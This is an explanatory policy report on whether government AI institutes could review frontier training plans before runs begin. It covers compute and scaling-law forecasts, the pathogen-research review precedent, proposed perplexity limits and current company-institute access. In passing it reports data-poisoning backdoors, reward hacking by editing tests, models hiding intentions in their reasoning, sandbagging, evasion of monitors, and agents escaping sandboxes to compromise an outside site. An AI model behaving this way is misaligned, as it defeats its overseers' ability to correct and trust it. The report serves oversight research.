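# Could Government AI Institutes Review Frontier Training Plans Before the Runs Begin?

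## What the institutes are, and what it would mean to review a training plan

Government AI institutes are public bodies that study and test the most advanced AI models. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and several other countries have smaller ones. Most of their work with companies is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an already trained model, usually shortly before its public release. Testers might check how much the model helps with a cyberattack, or whether a determined user can bypass its safeguards.

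Prospective review would happen much earlier. An outside reviewer judges a risky activity before it starts, and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. For AI, a company would show a reviewer its plan for training a new model and wait for an answer before starting. No government institute reviews training plans this way today. Whether one could depends on practical matters such as what a plan contains and whether companies have to hand it over.

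### From plan to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Long before the main training run, engineers train a series of small models, compare data mixtures and methods, and extrapolate with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of training data. They use the results to decide how big the full model should be, what data to train it on, how much computing power to reserve and what abilities to expect. The training plan is the set of documents that lay out these decisions, the security arrangements, the tests to run during training and the conditions for stopping. A company may have no single document called a training plan, and its contents could be spread across a budget request, configuration files and a safety policy.

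Pre-training comes next and takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The model starts as a network whose parameters are random numbers. The computers feed it text, code and images cut into small pieces called tokens, have it predict the next token, and after each batch adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Engineers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can resume training after a crash. People can also test these checkpoints, so they are a natural way to examine a model before training ends.

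The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and about four on the backward pass, which computes the adjustments. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need roughly 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Lawmakers like FLOP as a threshold largely because the company knows both inputs before it starts. The total is a much poorer guide to what the model will be able to do than to the size of the run, and the rule leaves out computing in the next stage.

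Post-training then turns the predictor into something people can use. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this debate, a training run usually means everything from the first step of pre-training to the end of post-training. After the run, or sometimes shortly before it ends, the company's staff may start using the model in their own work, which is called internal deployment. The company may release the model to the public weeks or months later, or never.

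Stepping in "before the run begins" is complicated because companies can post-train the same base model several times and sell each result as a new model. A rule that applied only at the start of pre-training would miss those later rounds, some of which add a lot of ability, while applying it to every round would produce a steady stream of reviews, many of them about small changes.

### The institutes

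The British institute came first. The government set it up in November 2023, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and built it on a task force that had been running since April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

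The department also set limits. AISI would not be a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". These limits make prospective review slightly awkward. AISI exists to prevent surprise, so it has an obvious reason to want training plans, which give about the earliest warning available. But its founders gave it no part in any decision, even at the late stage of release, and a verdict on a plan would be a much bigger decision than one on release.

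On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector moved there in the same reshuffle. AISI's website still named the old department on 12 October, the day AISI and the Cabinet Office put out a joint press release.

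The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation. NIST describes the centre in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security.

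It is less clear who directs the centre than the organisation chart suggests. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News carried an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), in which two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

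The European Union's AI Office is a regulator, unlike AISI and CAISI, which test models. The European Commission created it in early 2024, and it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The remaining institutes are closer to the British pattern. Japan opened one in February 2024 within a government technology agency, and Singapore gave the role to a university research centre a few months later. South Korea and Canada followed in November 2024. South Korea's institute is inside a state electronics laboratory, and Canada's is also abbreviated to CAISI. France's, from early 2025, coordinates existing agencies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the UK with such a body, and point out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

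### Where they act, and where a reviewer of plans would

By their own descriptions, AISI and CAISI work mainly around the time a model is released. AISI tests leading systems before and after launch. CAISI carries out pre-deployment evaluations and some targeted research under agreements that NIST announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Ministers also tend to focus on release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". That statement does not address whether companies should train such a system.

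The one hint of earlier involvement is AISI's statement that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their safety-related decisions. That access could be anything from a briefing on methods to detailed documents about a coming run. Either way, AISI is offering advice that the company can ignore.

| Stage | What AISI and CAISI do now | What a reviewer of plans would do |
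|---|---|---|
| Planning | No set role, though AISI sees something of companies' methods | Read the plan, then approve it, ask for changes or refuse |
| Pre-training | No set role | Check the results of agreed tests on checkpoints |
| Post-training | Test a near-final version, if the company provides one | Look again if the company departs from the plan |
| Internal deployment | Test during this period when release is near | Hold the company to any limits in the plan on internal use |
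| Release and after | Test shortly before release; AISI also tests afterwards | Compare the finished model with the forecast in the plan |

Only the top row is prospective review in the strict sense. The other rows are follow-up, but a review would accomplish little without them, because a company could get approval for one run and carry out another.

Reviewing plans before training is attractive because by the time a model reaches outside testers, the company has paid for the training and probably has a launch date. A worrying result is then more likely to lead to an extra safeguard than to a cancelled model. Some risks also arise before release. A thief can copy a model's parameters from the company's servers, and the company's staff may have been using the model as an agent for months.

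Someone reviewing a training plan has only forecasts, without the evidence that comes from giving a trained model a task and watching what happens. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded in AISI's founding paper that even evaluations of existing systems might not find the limits of their capabilities, and the limits of a system that nobody has built are surely harder to find. CAISI's current instructions also suit plan review poorly. NIST has it concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, and it is difficult to demonstrate anything with a model that does not exist yet.

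### The precedent in pathogen research

Biology has a longer history of reviewing work before it begins. Some biologists alter viruses to learn how a pandemic might start, and a laboratory accident could cause the outbreak they wanted to prevent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, mentions work that made influenza spread more easily between mammals as one reason people came to doubt the government's oversight. Reviewers have to judge such an experiment before it starts, because the virus is dangerous as soon as it exists and testing it afterwards does little to help.

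In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments of this type. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a review procedure known as the P3CO framework (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A scientist applied for a grant, in practice to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and NIH's ordinary peer reviewers judged the scientific merit. If the agency thought the project might create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen, it referred the proposal to a separate HHS group, which weighed the risks and benefits and sent back a recommendation. The recommendation was non-binding, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and the agency made the final funding decision.

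Only four projects ever went through the HHS P3CO framework, according to *Research Reviews* from ASPR, HHS's preparedness office. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* records that two of them had passed peer review in 2013 and received funding before the 2014 pause affected them, so the framework's reviewers reached them years after the first grant. The low count may mean that such experiments are rare. But the reviewers saw only what NIH chose to refer, so it may also mean that NIH read the definition narrowly.

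The rules have since changed twice. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, under which universities would screen their own projects first. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". ASPR explains that the replacement, issued in July 2026, gives reviews to a third-party body, which a federally funded research centre will run to preserve its independence. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support.

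*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu, is a longer account of the dispute over new US rules for research on high-risk pathogens. The policy bars federal funding for seven categories of experiment, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose existing federal money and become ineligible for new life-science grants for five years. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

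For AI, the most important part of this history is that the reviewer's power came from public money under every version of the rules. According to GAO, the ultimate sanction is that HHS agencies can decide not to fund or conduct the work if researchers cannot reduce the risks. The penalties in the 2026 policy are also financial. Privately funded laboratories fall outside these rules. Huxiu reports that the government is planning legislation to cover them, which Congress would have to pass.

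AI companies pay for their own training runs, so they are in the position of that private laboratory, and an institute that objected to a training plan would have no grant to withhold. Governments buy AI and could attach conditions to their contracts, but losing a contract would probably hurt a frontier company far less than losing federal grants hurts an academic virologist.

### Five things a reviewer would need

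The pathogen case also suggests two other requirements for reviewing training plans. First, the reviewer must be able to judge a plan before the run begins. Scientists complain that they cannot tell which studies the new rules forbid, even though a virologist's proposal names the virus and the change to it. A training plan mostly describes data, methods and computing power, and any dangerous ability appears only during the run. Second, the reviewer needs access to the plan and to enough of the company's evidence to check it. NIH had this access because scientists had to submit an application to get a grant.

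Biology reviews were backed by control over research funding, but an AI institute would need legal power to stop a company from carrying on after a refusal. Its mandate should also be free of conflicts of interest. The US government has just taken pathogen reviews away from the agencies that fund the research, and an AI institute may have a similar problem if its parent department is also responsible for spreading AI or promoting the national industry. Finally, the institute needs enough people who understand large training runs well enough to notice when a plan has something missing.

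## What can be judged before a training run begins

Before a training run, a company can tell a reviewer much more about what will go into the model than about the model that will result. A reasonably complete training plan would cover size and computing power, data, training methods, forecast capabilities, security of the weights (the model's parameters), tests at checkpoints, stopping conditions and planned internal deployment. The company chooses its chips, data and methods, so a reviewer can check those against records. Its plans for security, testing and stopping are promises, and a reviewer can at least judge whether they are specific enough for someone to tell later if the company kept them.

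### Size and computing power

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. The usual rule is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is pre-training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A reviewer can compare the planned training compute with the hardware reserved for the run. Suppose the company plans to use 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and has reserved 50,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If it expects to get 40% of that speed in practice, the chips will together deliver 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second, and the run should take 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the company has booked the chips for six months, the reviewer can ask how it plans to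 use the remaining time.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N should include only those. If each token uses a tenth of the total, the example run needs 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which could put it below a legal threshold it would otherwise exceed.

So a reviewer can establish the size of a run with fair confidence, but size has become a poor sign of danger. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and often far less. The example run above would be bigger than most of those runs, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the arithmetic whether it would produce a more capable model.

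### From size to predicted error

Scaling laws are supposed to fill that gap. The best-known one is now mostly history. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411/D<sup>0.28</sup>

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the error added by having limited parameters and limited data. With 1 trillion parameters (N), N<sup>0.34</sup> is about 12,000 and the first of these terms is 0.034. With 20 trillion tokens (D), D<sup>0.28</sup> is about 5,300 and the second is 0.078. The predicted loss is therefore about 1.80.

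Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data and found that the published constants fitted it badly. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) gives their corrected version, L = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2085/D<sup>0.366</sup>, which predicts a loss of about 1.88 for the same run. If the run used ten times the computing power, with the increase split evenly between parameters and data, the predicted loss would fall from 1.80 to 1.77 with the old constants and from 1.88 to 1.86 with the new ones. The gap between the two predictions is larger than the improvement either one predicts from a tenfold increase in computing power.

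The example is also an extreme extrapolation, since the model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest one in Hoffmann's fit. Companies fit curves to their own recent models and surely forecast more accurately. But to check such a curve, a reviewer would need the results of the small runs behind it, because they could learn very little from the final forecast alone.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show which dangerous abilities it will develop. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are ordinary words and punctuation. The average could fall by the same amount whether the model improved a little on every token or a lot on the few that matter for breaking into a computer.

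Long tasks make this worse. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and the model must get every one right. At 95% reliability per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99%, about 61%. A modest, steady improvement in per-step reliability can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

### Data and training methods

A reviewer can check where the data comes from, how much of each type there is and what the company has filtered out. Filtering removes documents that would teach something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. In October 2026 AISI published a test of filtering in protein models with openly available weights. The test showed that filtering was effective and selective, but that it may not withstand fine-tuning, a short round of further training. A reviewer should therefore rely less on filtering when a company plans to publish the weights,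 because outsiders could fine-tune the model to restore some of what filtering removed.

Sabotage of the data is much harder to spot. A 2025 study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A reviewer won't find 250 documents by reading a summary of 20 trillion tokens, but can reasonably ask who can add data and how the company would notice tampering.

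For training methods, the most important material to review is probably the reinforcement learning environments, which consist of the tasks the model attempts and the programs that grade it. If a grader rewards a model whenever its code passes some tests, and the model can edit the tests, training may teach it to cheat. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A reviewer could examine a sample but should expect to miss some flaws. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, so even specialist testers miss possible shortcuts.

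Some training methods might justify an objection based on the plan alone. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning could learn to hide them and keep misbehaving. A reviewer who saw a similar penalty in a plan would have good reason to ask for a change, even without knowing how capable the model would be.

### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

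A reviewer would most like to trust the plan's forecast of the model's capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many developers already name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The plan could therefore include a forecast of whether the run will produce a model with any of those capabilities.

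Researchers can predict simple test scores reasonably well when conditions are favourable. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the small models took about 1% of the computing power used for the larger ones. The researchers first predicted each larger model's error on a task, then converted the error into a score. Their forecasts came within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tasks, but missed by an average of about seven points on four others.

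That was a known recipe, applied to questions with fixed answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a review of published evidence by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, then predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was somewhat high but fairly close. A reviewer, however, needs a forecast for a particular run rather than for the whole field on a given date, and about abilities that are harder to test than software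 repair.

Trends also break, and at least two accelerated in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the old trend from February to November would have predicted a drop of about 0.017, but the new rate gives 0.117. OpenAI's planners may have foreseen this from their small runs, which is another reason for a reviewer to ask for those results.

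AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trend.

Both surprises were in the direction that should worry a safety reviewer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. That makes it harder to score old forecasts, let alone improve new ones.

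Even a poor forecast could still be useful to a reviewer. The company could predict a range of scores for each named test and state the tools and computing budget the model will have during the test. The reviewer could keep a record of how accurate earlier ranges were. If a range includes a dangerous threshold, it makes sense to assume the model will cross it and ask whether the safeguards are ready.

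### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might avoid the need to forecast individual abilities. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, and that lower values are better.

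OpenAI measured loss on held-out code from its own codebase. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These losses correspond to average (geometric mean) probabilities of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50% for the correct token. The losses are on a different scale from the 1.80 above because the text and the tokens differ.

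On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a policy based on this idea. Constantin (2026) summarises their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable AI can be relative to people, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

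Loss is useful for advance review because it is the one result a company can forecast fairly well before a run and then monitor throughout. The company could submit its predicted final loss and the small runs behind the prediction. The reviewer would compare the prediction with the current limit, then confirm at each checkpoint that the run was on course. Because loss falls gradually, the company could stop before reaching the limit.

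Someone would still have to choose the limit, and nobody has shown how. People saw the link between 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. His comparison of four OpenAI models makes the point well:

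| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores because Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large enough that the lack of reproducibility probably doesn't matter much.

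Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training set-up or the test format so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage for alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) discusses another problem from Kaplan's reply, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

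Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan has some reason to dislike a measure that OpenAI chose. But Mowshowitz, who works for neither company and broadly welcomed the idea, had already pointed out that perplexity covers only pre-training and varies with the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The standard fix for the tokeniser problem is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes. An institute could also keep a private test text and run every company's base model on it. Neither step would stop a company from deliberately training a model to look weaker at the pre-training stage.

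Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but they are much less useful for reviewing a plan, because testers need a trained model to measure the first two and the third depends on how staff then use it. OpenAI's measure suits advance review but leaves out much of the risk. With Kaplan's full set, reviewers would make most of their judgements at checkpoints and at the end of training.

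### What counts as one run

The reviewer also has to know which training the plan covers. A run had a fairly clear beginning and end when pre-training accounted for nearly all the computing, but reinforcement learning blurs that boundary. The model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it generates and about 6 for each token it learns from. If the example model generated 10 trillion tokens and learned from half of them, that would add 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than 40% of the pre-training total. The company would not know the exact figure beforehand, because attempts often get longer as the model learns to work on harder problems.

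Companies can also repeat this stage. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's data include Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which have nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. If they share a base model, as the losses suggest, a reviewer who looked only at pre-training would have seen one plan and missed the 10-point improvement.

Some capability gains require no further training. Engineers can connect a finished model to a web browser or a code interpreter, or let it work longer on each problem. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A company could therefore follow its approved training plan exactly and still produce a system much more capable than forecast.

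Training runs are getting more frequent. 机器之心 noticed that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. If each review took two months, the next model would often exist before the reviewer had finished with the previous one. A company could also avoid a size threshold by training up to it, saving a checkpoint and calling the rest a new run.

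One alternative to counting runs is to limit all the computing power a company uses to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), who propose this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They would exempt narrow safety research, so companies could use the rest of their computing power for it.

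This would have the big advantage of making it pointless to split a run. But the reviewer would then be approving a budget, and it is hard to tell from a budget whether a particular model will be dangerous. To judge models, a reviewer would have to track each one through its whole history, adding up the training since the last review and reviewing the model again when the total, or a checkpoint result, went outside the plan.

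### Security, tests and stopping conditions

Security of the model weights is the part of the plan best suited to advance review, because the protections have to be in place before there is much worth stealing. A reviewer can check who can copy the weights and how much data can leave the cluster, and can hire people to attempt a break-in. But how strong the protections need to be depends on how valuable or dangerous the model will be, so a capability forecast that is too low may lead to weak security.

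Before a training run begins, a reviewer can judge the schedule for checkpoint tests, the tests themselves and the people who will run them. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already called for evaluations at several points in a model's life, including during training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recommends that companies name their internal and external testing teams in advance, along with the support those teams will get, so that others can later check whether the company followed through.

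Test results from a checkpoint are harder to interpret than those from a finished model. Halfway through pre-training, a checkpoint is still a raw text predictor, which may respond to a question with more questions. Testers have to give it some quick post-training first, and if they rush this, the tests will understate what the final model can do. Later checkpoints behave more like the finished model but may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it.

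On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which addresses oversight during development. AISI warned that AI had advanced faster than several of the methods used to keep it safe, and that some risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. It set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and offered to develop them with companies and other governments. The guidance followed the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for secure development.

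This matters for prospective review because a reviewer can't easily defend refusing a plan if nobody has agreed on what a good one contains. AISI hopes the best practice could later inform formal technical standards, which would help a lot. But it wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements", so for now a company can still run its checkpoints however it likes, whatever the guidance recommends.

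Stopping conditions need the same precision as tests. A promise to pause if something concerning happens gives a reviewer nothing to check. A useful condition would name the test and the score that triggers a stop, the person who must stop the run, and what has to change before training resumes. Companies have already written some of this in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published such policies and that every policy it originally studied set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer could ask that the plan apply the company's thresholds to the specific run.

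Capability scores should not be the only trigger for a pause. Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Altman and Brockman also describe pausing training and testing in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox. A leading company can therefore stop when it wants to. But an incident prompted the pause, and a plan with conditions based only on test scores might have let the work continue.

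Reviewers can also judge plans for internal deployment before training begins. The company can specify which staff will use the model, what systems it can reach and how they will monitor it. AISI has relevant experience from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to find weaknesses. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed measuring how much of its AI research AI performs, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A reviewer could use today's figures as a baseline and limit changes from them. Testers can't investigate whether the next model will evade the monitors until they have it.

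### Sorting the items

Reviewers can check part of most items in a training plan before the run begins, but the rest has to wait. A reviewer could reasonably refuse a plan for weak security, missing test arrangements or a vague stopping rule, but would have far too little evidence to approve one on the grounds that the model will be safe.

| Plan item | Checkable in advance | Checkable only at checkpoints | Cannot yet be judged |
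|---|---|---|---|
| Size and computing power | Parameters, tokens, chips and pre-training FLOP | Total computing, including reinforcement learning | How dangerous a run of a given size will be |
| Data | Sources, filters and who can add data | Whether filtering kept a dangerous ability down | Whether the data contains a few planted documents |
| Training methods | A sample of environments; methods with known problems | Cheating and other unwanted behaviour | Effects of a new method at full scale |
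| Forecast capabilities | Predicted loss, the small runs behind it and past accuracy | Whether the model is ahead of the forecast | Which dangerous abilities will appear, and when |
| Security of the weights | Access controls and resistance to a trial break-in | Whether protection still matches the model's abilities | Resistance to attack by a much more capable model |
| Tests at checkpoints | Schedule, testers, tools and budget | Results | Whether a model is hiding an ability from every test |
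| Stopping conditions | Exact triggers and who must act | Whether the company stops when it should | Whether the triggers cover the danger that matters |
| Internal deployment | Permissions, monitoring and limits on use | Whether the model can evade the monitors | How much it will speed up the next model |

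## What AI companies show the institutes now, and how access was withheld in 2026

A reviewer can check a training plan only if the company shares it. The leading AI companies already share a lot with AISI and CAISI under voluntary agreements, but nearly all of it concerns models that have finished training or are close to it. In September 2026, AISI lost part of that access for a few weeks after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back.

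### The American agreements

The US centre made its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that usually has no legal force. The companies would give the institute their major new models before and after public release, and work with it on testing models and reducing their risks. Both agreements outlasted the change of president. In May 2026 a spokesperson described them as "ongoing", with updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

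On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

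Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these because they learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. A weapons specialist can write questions and mark the answers using knowledge that company staff are not allowed to see.

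In the announcement, NIST mentioned "information-sharing" but not training plans or checkpoints. It also described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, so CAISI could perhaps ask for a plan without drafting anything new. But the agreements' stated purposes include encouraging voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. A company that declined to show its plan would not break any promise that NIST has made public.

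### What AISI gets to see

AISI works with companies on similar terms, and its collaboration with OpenAI shows how much access companies can give. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, "helpful-only" models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. The work followed a weekly cycle, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's announcement.

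OpenAI was trusting AISI with sensitive inside information, since anyone who could read the monitors' reasoning would have a much better chance of getting past them. But all of it concerns how OpenAI controls its models, and someone reviewing a training plan would mostly need to know how OpenAI makes them.

AISI's December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind comes a little closer to covering training plans. The company agreed to share models, data and ideas for joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Data and ideas could in principle include parts of a training plan. But Google DeepMind did not mention training plans or checkpoints when it announced the memorandum, and it can choose what to share in a research project.

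Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, explains that outside evaluators may test a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Their findings inform the company's launch decision. Anthropic also saves checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", during training, but the results in the card come from the final ones unless it states otherwise. An outsider who compares the versions can learn what the safety training did to this model, but very little about what the company will do in the next run.

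### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI published AISI's findings next to its own. Two days before the release, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

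AISI received access before the launch. Its testers could evidently read Astra's raw reasoning, the text the model writes while working through a problem, which OpenAI does not normally show users. They also used the ordinary customer interface. AISI said only that its testing time was limited. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, places the testing in the same week as the launch, though some of the work may have started earlier. By comparison, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests.

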